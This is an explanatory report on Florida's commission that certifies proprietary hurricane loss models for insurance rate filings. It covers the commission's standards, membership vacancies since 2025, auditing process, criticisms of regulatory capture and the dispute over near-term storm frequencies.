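# The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology: how a state reviews proprietary risk models

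## What the commission is and what it reviews

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology is a twelve-seat panel that decides which computer models insurers may use to estimate hurricane losses when they ask the state to approve home insurance prices. The Florida Legislature created it in 1995. Every two years the commission revises its standards, a set of numbered requirements. The companies and universities that build hurricane models, known in Florida as modeling organizations, then submit their models for review. Contracted experts audit each model on site at the modeling organization, and the commission votes in a public meeting on whether the model meets every standard. Approval expires on a fixed date.

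Most of these models are commercial products, and their builders keep parts of them secret. The storms that matter most are also too rare to test a model by waiting for results. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, Heitfield (2026) judged that Florida probably has the country's most detailed and rigorous process for regulating catastrophe models. Regulators in other states may ask insurers to disclose which models they use, but they do not typically certify or audit the models. AI regulators face a comparable task when a developer defends its safety decisions with a quantitative risk model that outsiders cannot inspect.

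### How a hurricane model works

A hurricane model is a computer program that simulates many hypothetical hurricanes and computes the insured damage each would cause. Most consist of a hazard module for the storms and their winds, a vulnerability module for the damage, and a financial module for the insurance.

Suppose a wood-frame house is insured for $300,000 with a $6,000 deductible (all figures here are invented). The hazard module generates 10,000 simulated years of storms, including many years with no storm near the house, and calculates the strongest wind each storm brings to the address. The vulnerability module relates wind speed to average damage for each type of building. If a storm brings winds of 120 miles per hour and the average damage to this type of house at that speed is 10 percent, the damage is $30,000. The financial module subtracts the deductible, which leaves an insured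 loss of $24,000. The program repeats this for every storm. If the insured losses on the house add up to $9 million over the 10,000 years, the average is $900 a year. Dividing $900 by 300, the insured value in thousands of dollars, gives a loss cost of $3, which is the expected hurricane loss per year for each $1,000 of insurance. The probable maximum loss comes from the same simulation but describes bad years. For an insurer with many houses, the program totals the losses on all of them in each simulated year and ranks the years by size. The 1-in-100 probable maximum loss is the amount that only 100 of the 10,000 years exceed.

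The arithmetic in these models is simple, but choosing the inputs takes judgment. According to Heitfield, every Florida model starts from HURDAT, a record of Atlantic storm tracks since the 1850s kept by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Each modeling organization filters and adjusts the record in its own way. Some give less weight to older storms because they think those storms represent today's climate less well. Modelers also need a rule for generating storms that have never happened. According to NOAA's *Hurricane Catastrophe Modeling*, the state's public model treats a storm's motion and intensity as Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the storm's present state. For the damage curves, modeling organizations combine statistics on past losses, engineering studies and expert opinion in different proportions. Some also allow for the jump in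 labor and building material prices after a large disaster.

Running a simulation for longer does not settle any of these choices. In its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) (the 2025 report), the commission found that simulating enough storms makes random sampling error negligible. Any error in the assumptions stays the same size no matter how many storms are simulated, so a reviewer has to look at the assumptions.

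### Why Florida needed a referee

Hurricane Andrew hit near Homestead, south of Miami, on August 24, 1992 as a Category 5 storm. It caused about $15.5 billion in insured losses, which made it the costliest natural disaster in American history up to then. Official sources count at least 11 insolvent insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026), and an industry body counts at least 16 failures over 1992 and 1993.

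Many insurers had priced hurricane risk from their own past claims, actuarial projections and their underwriters' judgment. Past claims work for pricing car accidents, which happen every day, but a few decades of claims from one stretch of coast may include no great hurricane. In *Catastrophe Models*, a talk to fellow actuaries, Martin Simons (2012) concluded from Andrew, Hugo (1989) and Iniki (1992) that earlier estimates of possible losses had been seriously inadequate and that claims data gave no credible basis for pricing rare events.

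An alternative already existed in the simulations of catastrophe losses sold by Applied Insurance Research (AIR), which Karen Clark had founded in 1987. The firm had only about 30 clients when Andrew struck, as she told Johnson (2017), in *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*. Within hours of landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, while early industry projections were about half that or less. After the claims came in, insurers wanted models. The episode was weaker evidence for using the models to set prices than it seemed. AIR already knew where the storm had landed and how strong it was when it made its estimate, so the result tested the firm's figures for property and damage. It did not test the firm's figures for how often such storms occur, which matter just as much in setting a yearly price.

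Florida law requires that insurance rates be "neither excessive nor inadequate", and judging a rate by that standard requires an estimate of long-run hurricane losses. Past claims no longer provided a credible estimate. The models did, so regulators could not ignore them, but they could not check them properly either. The models were proprietary, and modeling organizations have been unwilling to explain their trade secrets in public meetings that competitors may attend. Actuaries also disagreed about the new methods.

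The legislature responded by creating a panel of experts. The law favored computer models from the start. In findings now in section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025), the legislature credited computer modeling with greatly improving hurricane loss projections, made it state policy to encourage "the most sophisticated actuarial methods", and called for expert evaluation of models "in order to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". It also asked the commission to consider methods with the potential for "improving" the accuracy or reliability of projections. The commission interprets "improving" as a comparison with the methods in use before 1995, which is not a high standard because the field had just failed to foresee Hurricane Andrew's losses.

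### What the commission decides

The commission adopts findings on whether particular methods, standards or models are accurate or reliable for projecting hurricane losses and probable maximum losses. It does not set insurance rates. Final authority over rates belongs to the Office of Insurance Regulation, which reviews insurers' rate requests, and the state's Financial Services Commission. But these requests must use models the commission has accepted, and the State Board of Administration must, as far as feasible, use accepted methods to set premiums for the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses.

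The statute does not define "accurate" or "reliable", so the commission wrote definitions of its own:

- A model is accurate if it meets the standards that the commission has adopted to assure scientifically acceptable projections. The commission adds that accuracy cannot necessarily mean exact agreement with known facts, because that would contradict the nature of this kind of modeling.
- A model is reliable if repeated use consistently produces statistically similar results, without inherent or known bias.

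The first definition is partly circular, since a model counts as accurate when it satisfies the body judging its accuracy. The commission does consider real losses, because one of its statistical standards concerns the replication of known hurricane losses. But acceptance means that a model has met a list of requirements, and how good its forecasts are depends on how demanding those requirements are. They fall into six groups. Three cover the parts of a model (meteorology, the vulnerability of buildings, and actuarial calculation), and the other three cover statistics, computing, and general matters such as the modelers' qualifications.

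The legislature gave the new body little time. Under the early law, which the Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (1999) preserve, the commission had to adopt its first methods or standards by the end of 1995 and specify acceptable models, or acceptable ranges of model output, by July 1, 1996. It met both deadlines with a procedure in three steps. First it identified models to review. A modeling organization could submit one, the commission could ask for one, or a model could arrive by referral after the Department of Insurance, the predecessor of today's Office of Insurance Regulation, had rejected it. Then the commission analyzed the model through a written description, the builders' credentials, a set of tests, an on-site review and a presentation. Last, it adopted a finding, for which it had three options:

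- accept the model;
- accept it subject to modification;
- reject it.

The analysis resembled what financial firms were doing at the time. Pielke, Dowton and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*, cited a 1997 account from the credit rating agency Moody's in which evaluators examined the historical input data, varied the parameters to see how the output changed, compared models with one another and read the modelers' résumés. Pielke and colleagues wrote that Florida's criteria were similar. In 2003 the commission reorganized its documents and attached the written questions and tests to individual standards, but the on-site review and the presentation remain separate stages.

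The commission has so far reviewed only computer simulations, on the ground that no other approach to estimating these losses is widely accepted, though the law allows it to review other methods. A 2014 law added models of residential flood losses, which the commission reviews separately under their own standards. It accepted three flood models in November 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024).

### The accepted models

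Nine modeling organizations have had a hurricane model accepted since 1996. The table combines the overview in the 2025 report with the commission's current list, *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* (2026), last revised on August 12, 2026. The years in the table are those of the standards, which the commission issued every year from 1996 to 2009 and has issued every odd-numbered year since 2011.

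| Modeling organization | Standards under which the commission accepted its model | Model version accepted under the 2023 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk (formerly Applied Insurance Research, then AIR Worldwide) | every set from 1996 to 2023 | 3.0.0 |
| Cotality (formerly EQECAT, then CoreLogic) | every set from 1997 to 2023 | Florida Hurricane Model 2025 |
| Moody's (formerly Risk Management Solutions) | every set from 1997 to 2023 | 25.0 |
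| Tillinghast–Towers Perrin | 1998 | none |
| E.W. Blanch Company | 1998, 1999, 2000 | none |
| Applied Research Associates | every set from 1999 to 2021 | none |
| Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model (Florida International University) | every set from 2006 to 2023 | 8.3 |
| Karen Clark & Company | 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023 | 5.0 |
| Impact Forecasting | 2019, 2021, 2023 | 3.0 |

Few organizations have had accepted models at any one time. There was one under the 1996 standards, there were seven under the 2019 and 2021 standards, and there are six now. Karen Clark founded one of the six, AIR, and later co-founded another, Karen Clark & Company. Applied Research Associates dropped off the list when its last acceptance, which appears in the commission's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2021 Hurricane Standards* (2025), expired on November 1, 2025. The overview omits models that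 the commission rejected or that organizations withdrew, so readers can't calculate a pass rate from it.

University researchers built the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, while the other models the commission reviews are commercial products. NOAA describes its purpose as providing an open, public method for estimating the average yearly insured loss from hurricane wind. State law requires that a public model be available to all insurers and the regulator, and regulators use this one when they review rate requests. The commission reviews it like any other model.

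The commission accepts an exact version of a model running on an exact version of its software. Moody's has thirteen entries on the August 2026 list, all for the same hurricane model, because the company kept updating the software that runs it. In a letter about one of these updates, the commission's acting chair, Martin (2025), confirmed that the new combination was functionally equivalent to the accepted one and gave it the same expiry date.

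### One review cycle

Modeling organizations have about a year after new standards take effect to prepare. An organization that wants a review must then send a letter declaring its model ready and a submission, which consists of the document and data files it uses to argue that the model meets every standard. The deadline for the 2025 standards was November 1, 2026, a Sunday, so under the commission's rules it moved to the next working day, Monday, November 2.

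Who filed is unclear because in August 2026, before the deadline, the commission's website listed hurricane submissions only under the 2021 and 2023 standards. The six organizations with accepted models have a reason to file, since their current acceptances all end in November 2027. The cycles overlap so that one set of acceptances is still in force while the commission reviews models for the next. Acceptances under the 2021 standards ended in November 2025 and those under the 2023 standards end in November 2027, so the present cycle should end in November 2029.

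- **October 28, 2025:** the commission adopts the 2025 standards, which take effect on November 1.
- **November 1, 2026:** deadline for notification and submissions.
- **January 2027:** the commission meets to review the submissions.
- **January to April 2027:** on-site reviews.
- **April to May 2027:** additional verification reviews, where a model needs one.
- **May to July 2027:** the commission votes on each model.
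- **November 1, 2027:** acceptances under the 2023 standards expire, and the next revision of the standards is due to take effect.
- **November 1, 2029:** acceptances under the 2025 standards expire.

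## Appointing the commission and its auditors

Florida law reserves five of the commission's twelve seats for the holders of particular posts. For each of the other seven, an official must appoint someone with a specified occupation and expertise. The table combines the requirements in the 2025 report with the commission's member list of August 25, 2026, when five seats were vacant.

| Seat | Requirement | Who fills it | Member in August 2026 |
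|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer advocate | Florida's Insurance Consumer Advocate | comes with the post | Tasha Carter |
| Catastrophe Fund | senior State Board of Administration employee who runs the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund | comes with the post | Gina Wilson |
| Citizens Property Insurance Corporation | executive director, or a full-time employee with actuarial experience | comes with the post, or the director's choice | Tim Cerio |
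| Emergency management | director of the state division, or a full-time employee | comes with the post, or the director's choice | Jared Perdue |
| Catastrophe Fund Advisory Council | the council's actuary | comes with the post, which the State Board of Administration fills | Kathleen Hurta |
| Office of Insurance Regulation | actuary responsible for property insurance rate filings | director of the office | Peshala Disanayaka |
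| Structural engineering | licensed engineer and full-time state university professor with expertise in wind mitigation | Governor | Sean Martin |
| Insurance industry | full-time actuary at an insurer with at least 1 percent of Florida's homeowner premiums | Chief Financial Officer | vacant |
| Insurance finance | full-time state university professor with a background in actuarial science | Chief Financial Officer | vacant |
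| Statistics | full-time state university professor with a background in insurance | Chief Financial Officer | vacant |
| Computer system design | full-time state university professor | Chief Financial Officer | vacant |
| Meteorology | full-time state university professor who specializes in hurricanes | Chief Financial Officer | vacant |

Citizens is a property insurer that the state created. The Chief Financial Officer, an elected official, heads the Department of Financial Services, where the consumer advocate works.

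### Why the seats are mixed

A full commission has four public officials, three actuaries and five professors, with no seat for modeling organizations. The professors bring knowledge of meteorology, engineering and statistics. The actuarial disputes the commission was created to resolve depended on these subjects, which few actuaries could check for themselves. The professors also draw a state salary, so they have less to gain from a high or low loss estimate than an insurer's employee does. Some of the officials represent organizations or people affected by the estimates. The Catastrophe Fund and Citizens both base prices on hurricane loss estimates, and the consumer advocate represents the people who pay.

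In 2013 the legislature added the seat for a structural engineer, enlarging the commission from eleven members to twelve. The engineer must know about wind mitigation, meaning features such as shutters and roof straps that reduce damage. Until then no seat had required knowledge of how buildings fail in high winds, although every model depends on its damage curves. A Florida House bill, *HB 819* (2013), would have added more than one member and restored yearly revisions of the standards. In 2023 the legislature allowed the heads of Citizens and the Division of Emergency Management to each send a designee. Citizens' designee must have actuarial experience, which the law does not require of its executive director.

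Choosing professors only from state universities has a drawback, because one of those universities builds a model. According to the commission's member list for March 2023, the meteorology expert was Hugh Willoughby of Florida International University, which builds the public model. Other Florida state universities have meteorologists, so the overlap is avoidable, but the law does not prohibit it.

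The commission's published lists give no start dates, so they show only a minimum length of service. Steve Paris (statistics), Timothy Barnett (insurance industry) and Patricia Born (insurance finance) were all members in March 2023 and still members in January 2025. Paris had moved from vice chair to chair by October 2023.

### Hiring the auditors

Commissioners receive travel expenses but no pay, and most of the seats require a full-time job elsewhere. Contracted auditors, known as the Professional Team, do the detailed checking. Staff of the State Board of Administration select them under the board's procurement policy, and the board signs a separate contract with each auditor. The 2025 report describes "an aggressive recruiting process" in which staff consider each candidate's qualifications, experience, ability to do the work, availability when the commission needs it done, fees, and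 any conflicts of interest.

These criteria do not define a conflict of interest for an auditor or require any gap between working for a modeling organization and auditing one. The lack of a required gap matters because the field has so few employers.

The team must cover five disciplines, and in November 2025 it had at least two people in each:

- **Meteorology:** Jimmy Booth, Mark Powell and Colin Zarzycki.
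- **Statistics:** Mark Johnson, the team leader, and Chris Nachtsheim.
- **Structural engineering:** Greg McLellan and Masoud Zadeh.
- **Actuarial science:** Steve Kolk and Stuart Mathewson.
- **Computer and information science:** Paul Fishwick and Kevin Moran.

Eight of the eleven have doctorates. The other three are a licensed engineer and two credentialed actuaries.

The auditors report to the board's staff, who choose the team leader, schedule the reviews and brief the team before and after each one. All five staff members named in the 2025 report work for the Catastrophe Fund. The auditors also help develop the tests that models must pass, and the team leader prepares answers when modeling organizations ask what a standard means.

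Auditors verify information and make observations, but the commission's rules bar them from giving an opinion on whether a model, or any part of it, is appropriate. That judgment is left to the commissioners, who vote in public. The arrangement works best when some commissioners can follow the technical evidence themselves.

### Money, contacts and conflicts

The State Board of Administration pays for the commission's travel, expenses and staff as a cost of running the Catastrophe Fund. It also hires the auditors, so modeling organizations cannot pick a lenient one.

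The board has no authority over the commission's findings, but it influences the commission in other ways. It names the chair each year, appoints the actuary who fills the Advisory Council seat, manages the auditors and has final approval of the budget. A new project needs a cost estimate, a timetable and a commission vote, and the commission must identify it before January 1 for it to be funded. The board's trustees are the governor, the Chief Financial Officer and the attorney general. As Milliman's *Political winds in a peak hurricane state* explains, these three officials together also run the Catastrophe Fund and can appoint or remove its executive director. The governor and the Chief Financial Officer also appoint half of the commission.

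The fund has a stake in the outcome because its premiums depend on the accepted models, and its chief operating officer votes on which models to accept.

The commission's rules also bar commissioners, auditors and modeling organizations from directly contacting either of the other two groups about commission business. Messages go through the board's staff instead. The rules make exceptions for commissioners who attend an on-site review and for remote reviews, and a chair may work with staff to clarify a suggested change to the standards.

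These bans make private lobbying harder. They also address a concern stated in the rules, that one commissioner could gain influence by learning something the others do not know. But they also make staff gatekeepers, because a commissioner who is puzzled by an audit finding cannot phone the auditor who made it.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more permissive. They treat general conflicts as inherent in a panel of experts, but a commissioner with a special conflict must give notice and withdraw from the matter. A special conflict exists when the commissioner, a relative, a business associate or a principal who retains the commissioner stands to gain or lose directly from the vote. A speculative or uncertain benefit does not count. An insurer's actuary can therefore normally vote on a model that the insurer might later use in a rate filing, because any gain depends on several later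 decisions. The law reserves a seat for a working insurance actuary, which would hardly be possible without some rule of this kind.

Florida's open-meeting law, the Sunshine Law, also applies to the commission. If two commissioners discuss anything on which the commission might foreseeably act, that legally counts as a meeting, even during a coffee break or by email. Such a meeting must be announced in advance, open to the public, and recorded by a court reporter. The main exception is the closed meeting for trade secrets. Formal decisions require a roll call, and every commissioner present must vote unless a special conflict applies.

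Florida law also shields the commission from legal challenge. Nobody can sue commissioners over actions they take in the role, and the legislature exempted the commission's standards and processes from chapter 120, the state's administrative procedure law. A modeling organization or consumer group that objects to a standard therefore has less legal leverage over the commission than over an ordinary agency. This protects the experts from pressure but removes an outside check on their work.

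### The vacancies since 2025

In January 2025, the commission's chair and vice chair, Paris and Barnett, both held seats that Florida's Chief Financial Officer (CFO) fills. Jimmy Patronis, then the CFO, resigned in March after winning election to Congress, according to The Capitolist's *Gov. DeSantis Appoints Sen. Blaise Ingoglia as Florida CFO*. By May 22, the commission listed all five CFO-appointed seats as vacant. In June, The Florida Channel's *6/11/25 Capitol Update Extended* linked the lack of a CFO to the loss of five commissioners, whom the state now considered ineligible to serve.

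The change of officeholder caused the vacancies because, by statute, these five members serve until the end of the term of the officer who appointed them. The state treated Patronis's term as over when he left, though "term" could also mean the full period for which voters had elected him, which ran to January 2027. The statute does not let members stay on until they are replaced, and it sets no deadline for filling a vacancy.

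On July 16, 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis named Blaise Ingoglia, a home builder and state senator, to succeed Patronis as chief financial officer, which gave the state an officer who could appoint replacements (Insurance Journal, *DeSantis Names Ingoglia CFO*, 2025). All five seats were still vacant more than thirteen months later, on August 25, 2026, so Patronis's departure does not explain why they stayed empty. The reason is unclear. Ingoglia won election to the office on November 3, 2026, and still has the power to fill the seats (Millán, *Ingoglia defeats Taddeo, continuing GOP control of CFO cabinet seat*, 2026).

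The vacancies left the commission with seven members, the minimum for a quorum. The quorum is a majority of all twelve seats, including vacant ones, so a single absence prevents any vote, although members can take part by phone or video. When all seven attend, four votes are enough to accept a model.

The commission kept working all the same. Its agenda for June 11–13, 2025 began with the election of a presiding chair, followed by decisions on six models. Insurance Journal reported that the commission accepted the first two, from Karen Clark & Company and Cotality. All six are now on the accepted list. In October the commission adopted the 2025 standards on schedule.

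The lost expertise is harder to replace than the lost votes. The seven remaining members include two actuaries and a structural engineer, but nobody in a seat reserved for meteorology, statistics or computing, which account for three of the six groups of standards. The Professional Team has experts in all three subjects, but they may not vote or give an opinion on whether a model is appropriate. A commissioner can ask them whether a modeling organization did what it described. The commission itself must decide whether the organization's method of generating storms is good enough, and it has had no meteorologist of its own to consult.

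The commission also lost its stable leadership. Martin, the structural engineer, signed the 2025 report as acting chair and was still listed that way on the agenda for January 6, 2026. The August 2026 list names no chair or vice chair, although the State Board of Administration is supposed to appoint a chair every year.

The commission may soon have another vacancy. Cerio, who holds the Citizens seat, will step down as the insurer's chief executive in January 2027, according to *Florida Citizens' CEO Cerio to Step Down in January* (Rabb, 2026). The commission plans to review the new submissions that month. A successor would take the seat automatically, but if it were empty for even one meeting while the other five vacancies remained, the commission would have six members and could not vote. Staggered terms, or a rule that members stay until they are replaced, would have prevented most of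 these vacancies.

### The argument that the commission is open to capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of a group it is supposed to oversee. Weinkle (2020), in *Experts, Regulatory Capture, and the "Governor's Dilemma"*, makes this kind of argument about hurricane science as a whole. She uses historical background and brief case studies to show close ties between the insurance industry and researchers whom people largely assume to be outside it. The industry helps direct, fund and validate the science used to estimate hurricane risk, which in her view puts the industry's interests first. This involvement may also narrow the debate about disaster losses to the question of how to price insurance.

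The dilemma in her title is that a regulator who leaves the research to industry loses control over how society understands the risk, but one who takes more control may hold back the knowledge needed to manage the risk.

Case studies like these can show that the ties exist and how they work, but they do not measure how much those ties change a loss estimate. The argument is still a problem for Florida because the commission judges whether a model is scientifically acceptable. If industry money has influenced which questions scientists study, even honest commissioners and auditors who apply the standards carefully will carry that influence into their findings.

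Weinkle had gone further in her doctoral dissertation, *The Prediction Racket* (2013), which examined the politics of Florida's insurance rates from 2002 to 2011. She concluded that decision makers had no means of judging the scientific quality of the models, which therefore served as "political tools" for whichever rates an interest group preferred. The commission exists to provide that means, so her conclusion implies that its approval does not settle a model's quality. She has a point, since the commission accepts several models at once and does not rank them. But calling them "simply" political tools is too strong, because they must pass an audit before insurers can use them in a rate filing. Her acknowledgments also list substantial support from ICAT Managers, an insurance business, during her last year of writing. Industry funding evidently did not stop her from criticizing the industry's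 models, though one dissertation is little evidence about the field.

The commission's rules are evidence against the cruder forms of the charge. One of the commission's twelve seats is reserved for private insurers, and it has been empty since 2025. Modeling organizations cannot choose their auditors or approach commissioners privately, and every vote is on the record.

In 2007 the auditors also faulted a model from Risk Management Solutions, now part of Moody's, even though the commission had accepted the company's models every year since 1997. The new model projected hurricane losses over the next five years, whereas earlier accepted models had taken a long-term view. The Professional Team concluded that it failed a number of standards, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007). The company could have asked for a second audit or argued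 its case before the commission, but it withdrew the model. One case from almost twenty years ago is limited evidence, though, and even strict audits would not resolve Weinkle's concern about who shapes the underlying science.

Politicians and consumers can also press for the estimates they want. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, Florida insurers raised prices sharply and refused to renew many policies. In November 2006 Governor-elect Charlie Crist called for a special legislative session to bring relief. *Market Reaction to Regulatory Capture and Political Risk in a Highly-Salient Environment* (2010), a paper in the *Journal of Insurance Regulation*, treated that call as a sign of capture by consumer groups. A politician who has promised lower premiums has an interest in which models insurers may use, but the paper is about insurance pricing in general and provides no evidence that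 anyone influenced the commission.

The commission is more exposed to political influence here, because the Chief Financial Officer, an elected official, appoints five of its members and helps approve its budget. The statute allows the officer to remove those members early only for cause. But it does not prevent the officer from leaving their seats empty, and vacancies have already left the commission without most of its scientists.

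## Writing the standards

The 2025 set has 38 hurricane standards. A model must meet each one unless the commission votes that the standard does not apply. The table follows the list in the 2025 report.

| Group | Standards | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | scope of the model, staff qualifications, use of AI, editing of the submission |
| Meteorological | 6 | the historical storms behind the model, storm characteristics and their probabilities, wind patterns, strengthening and weakening |
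| Statistical | 6 | fit to historical data, sensitivity and uncertainty, replication of known losses |
| Vulnerability | 4 | damage to buildings and contents, extra living expenses, protective features such as shutters |
| Actuarial | 8 | insured property, coverages, deductibles, loss costs and probable maximum losses |
| Computer and information | 10 | documentation, code, testing, revision, security, AI in software engineering |

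The standards differ in how much they leave to judgment. Some state a physical fact that the model must reproduce. Others require methods "consistent with current state of the science", which the commission defines as techniques or data that clearly improve the science, whether or not they are proprietary. Several allow a modeling organization to depart from the historical record if it justifies doing so. Wording like this keeps a standard from becoming outdated between revisions, but the commission must decide case by case what counts as justified.

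### The parts of a standard

Standard M-6, on the logical relationships between a hurricane's characteristics, is one of the shortest. It sets two requirements, both of which assume that everything else stays constant. The wind pattern must become more lopsided as the storm moves faster, because forward motion adds to the wind on one side and subtracts from it on the other. Winds must also slow down over rougher ground, such as forest or suburbs.

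The standard's one-sentence purpose is to demonstrate that the modeled winds are physically consistent. Three disclosures follow, which the modeling organization answers in its public submission. It must describe how it represents lopsided storms, supply a table of storm sizes, and explain those sizes in light of observations. Eight audit items then list what the Professional Team will inspect on site, including animations of the wind over time. At least one animation must show Hurricane Andrew making landfall, crossing Florida and going back out to sea.

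Three forms go with the standard. One contains maps of maximum winds, and another is the table of storm sizes. The third is a statement, signed by an expert, that the model meets all the meteorological standards and that nobody influenced the expert's opinion.

Disclosures are public, while audit items cover material that the modeling organization considers a trade secret. Competitors read the public submissions, so the commission tries not to make one organization reveal more than the others. If a concern about one model needs to be documented publicly, the commission adds a disclosure to the standard, and every organization must answer it.

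### How the commission revises the standards

The commission adopted its first standards for computer models on June 3, 1996. When it revised the standards every year, modeling organizations had little time to respond to the changes. For example, the commission adopted the 2008 standards in mid-September 2008 and was discussing submissions under them by March 19, 2009. A 2009 law gave the organizations more time by moving revisions to odd-numbered years. The commission can still amend its documents between revisions, as it did in December 2007 and July 2009.

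Some changes begin as inquiries, research questions the commission gives to the Professional Team. In 2003 the team reported on demand surge, the jump in labor and material prices after a disaster. The commission added demand surge to the standards after the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons provided enough data. In 2019 the commission considered whether models should reflect lawsuits and claims practices, which can raise the cost of a storm, and decided against it for now.

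Committees of commissioners then draft the revisions, going through each standard in turn. Modeling organizations, insurers, regulators and members of the public can take part. The committees look for consensus and hold no binding votes. Staff and the Professional Team write up the agreed changes for the full commission, which votes by roll call on one group of standards at a time. Any commissioner can ask for a separate vote on a single standard. In 2025 the committees met from September 16 to 18, about six weeks before the final vote.

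Outsiders who want to change the standards must submit the exact words they would add or remove, called amendatory language, at least ten business days before the meeting. In the same submission, they must state the problem and explain how the new words solve it. The committee chair then decides whether the committee considers the proposal, and the commission's chair can later keep it from reaching a vote.

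The rule saves the commission from debating vague complaints. It also favors people who already know the document well, including staff at modeling organizations. A commissioner may draft language in response to an outsider's concern, so the consumer advocate's seat has some practical value.

Modelers who know the document can still fail to change it. In September 2007 the commission rejected nearly all the changes that private modelers proposed. This is evidence against the idea that modelers write their own rules, but it doesn't show whether the proposals were good.

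The 2025 revision added three standards, and the commission labeled another 31 as significantly revised, leaving four unchanged apart from any editing. The label covers any change of substance to a standard, disclosure, form or audit item, so some of the 31 changes may be small. The commission's principles direct it to give priority to new and modified standards when it reviews a model, but this hardly narrows the work because 34 of the 38 standards are new or modified.

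All six meteorological standards changed while the commission's meteorology seat was vacant. The commission probably relied more than usual on the Professional Team and on comments from modeling organizations for the technical wording.

### What "accurate" means

The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, but the first standard, G-1, requires a model to project "accurate and reliable" losses. This makes the definition circular, so this clause of G-1 adds nothing to the other requirements.

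The commission replies that no such model can match known facts exactly. This is true, but few critics ask for an exact match. Weather forecasts are not exact either, yet people can still check whether it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain.

*Catastrophe Models: Boon or Bane?* proposed a similar check for catastrophe models. Researchers would adjust the losses from past hurricanes for changes in society since then, such as growth in property at risk. The adjusted losses would serve as a simple public benchmark, and a model would have skill if it outperformed that benchmark. Skill defined this way does not depend on the opinion of the body that approves the model.

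The historical record in the 2025 standards has 16 Category 4 and 5 landfalls in Florida over 125 years, or about one every eight years. These storms account for much of the loss, so a regulator might wait decades for a fair comparison between a model and the benchmark, but the commission has to decide on a new version every two years. The benchmark is still useful as a long-run check on the whole system, though it cannot replace the standards for deciding which models to accept.

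The circularity is also less serious in practice than in theory. Many standards refer to evidence the commission does not control, including the federal storm record, insurance claims and peer-reviewed research, and a model can fail against any of these. The definition describes the goal as "scientifically acceptable" projections, and "acceptable" would be a more honest word for the result than "accurate". It would also make clear why the commission can approve two models with different estimates, which is harder to understand if both are called accurate.

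The definition of "reliable" has two parts, consistency and lack of bias. Anyone with access to the software can check its consistency by running it again. Bias is harder to detect because a reviewer needs to know roughly what the right answer is, and modelers and the commission disagreed about that in the years after 2005.

### The dispute over near-term storm rates

A loss cost is roughly the number of storms per year multiplied by the average loss per storm. If a modeler raises the frequency of every kind of storm by a fifth, the loss cost also rises by about a fifth. The loss cost therefore depends heavily on which years are used to calculate the frequency.

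Research since 1990 has suggested that Atlantic hurricane activity rises and falls in long cycles. Under this hypothesis, a busy period lasts 20 to 30 years and is followed by a quiet one like the 1980s. An average over the whole record would then be too low for a busy period and too high for a quiet one.

In October 2005, weeks after Hurricane Katrina, Risk Management Solutions (RMS) brought four hurricane scientists together in Bermuda for an expert elicitation, a procedure that turns specialists' judgments into numbers. RMS used the results to estimate how many hurricanes would make landfall over the next five years, and in 2006 it raised the storm rates in its model. That year Robert Muir-Wood, the firm's chief research officer, told state insurance regulators that models of the near future needed to include climate change.

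Five-year rates made prices depend on recent weather again, and consumer groups objected that the industry was breaking its word. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Hurricanes, Risk Models, and Insurance*, consumers had been told to expect stable prices after the large increases that followed Andrew, because projections would no longer depend on short-term weather history.

In 2006 the commission kept its requirement that modelers update storm frequencies every year, so that leaving out one busy or quiet season would not bias the results. It also required every model to start from the complete federal storm record. RMS withdrew its five-year model in 2007 after the auditors criticized it.

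The commission held a workshop on short-term storm frequency on January 29 and 30, 2009, and returned to the subject in July. It concluded that its existing procedures were enough to review a model that accounted for cycles lasting decades. It could therefore consider such a model, but it did not endorse the science behind it.

The near-term models' early loss predictions far exceeded actual losses, according to a Karen Clark & Company report described in Pielke (2010), a blog post by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. The report concluded that the projections were not credible enough for pricing insurance or setting solvency standards.

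A few quiet years are weak evidence against a higher landfall rate, though. The record in the 2025 standards lists 75 Florida hurricane landfalls in 125 years, or 0.6 a year, and none from 2006 through 2010. If landfalls are independent and occur at a constant rate, the probability of five years without one is e<sup>−0.6×5</sup>, or about 5 percent. If a near-term model had used a rate 40 percent higher, the probability would have been about 1.5 percent. The quiet years therefore favor the long-run rate by roughly three to one, which is not enough to rule out the higher rate if there is a good reason to expect more storms.

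The method drew stronger criticism than the results. In November 2010 Paige St. John investigated the Bermuda meeting for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune and reported that the new rates had opened an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and the money they needed, and that two of the four scientists no longer supported the estimates. In a post that month, Pielke (2010) called the exercise questionable atmospheric science and bad social science. He also pointed to an apparent conflict of interest, because some of RMS's clients benefit when forecasts put risk above the historical average. He wanted RMS to stop predicting landfalls and let its customers decide what to assume about the future.

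The $82 billion was a shortfall in insurers' funds, and homeowners would pay only part of it, over several years, although Pielke (2012) later wrote in a mocking post that the change had cost Florida homeowners the full amount. The commission's resistance could not fully protect homeowners from higher premiums. It controls the models used for hurricane losses in rate filings, but companies that sell reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, can use any model they like. Florida insurers try to recover the cost of reinsurance from policyholders.

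Weinkle and Pielke extended the argument in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017). They challenged two assumptions behind calls for insurance prices to reflect the "true" risk: that science can measure the risk accurately, and that the measurement should decide the price. They argued that when people accept both, a disagreement about who should pay for hurricanes becomes a technical dispute over estimates. Pielke supervised Weinkle's dissertation, so the two are not independent critics.

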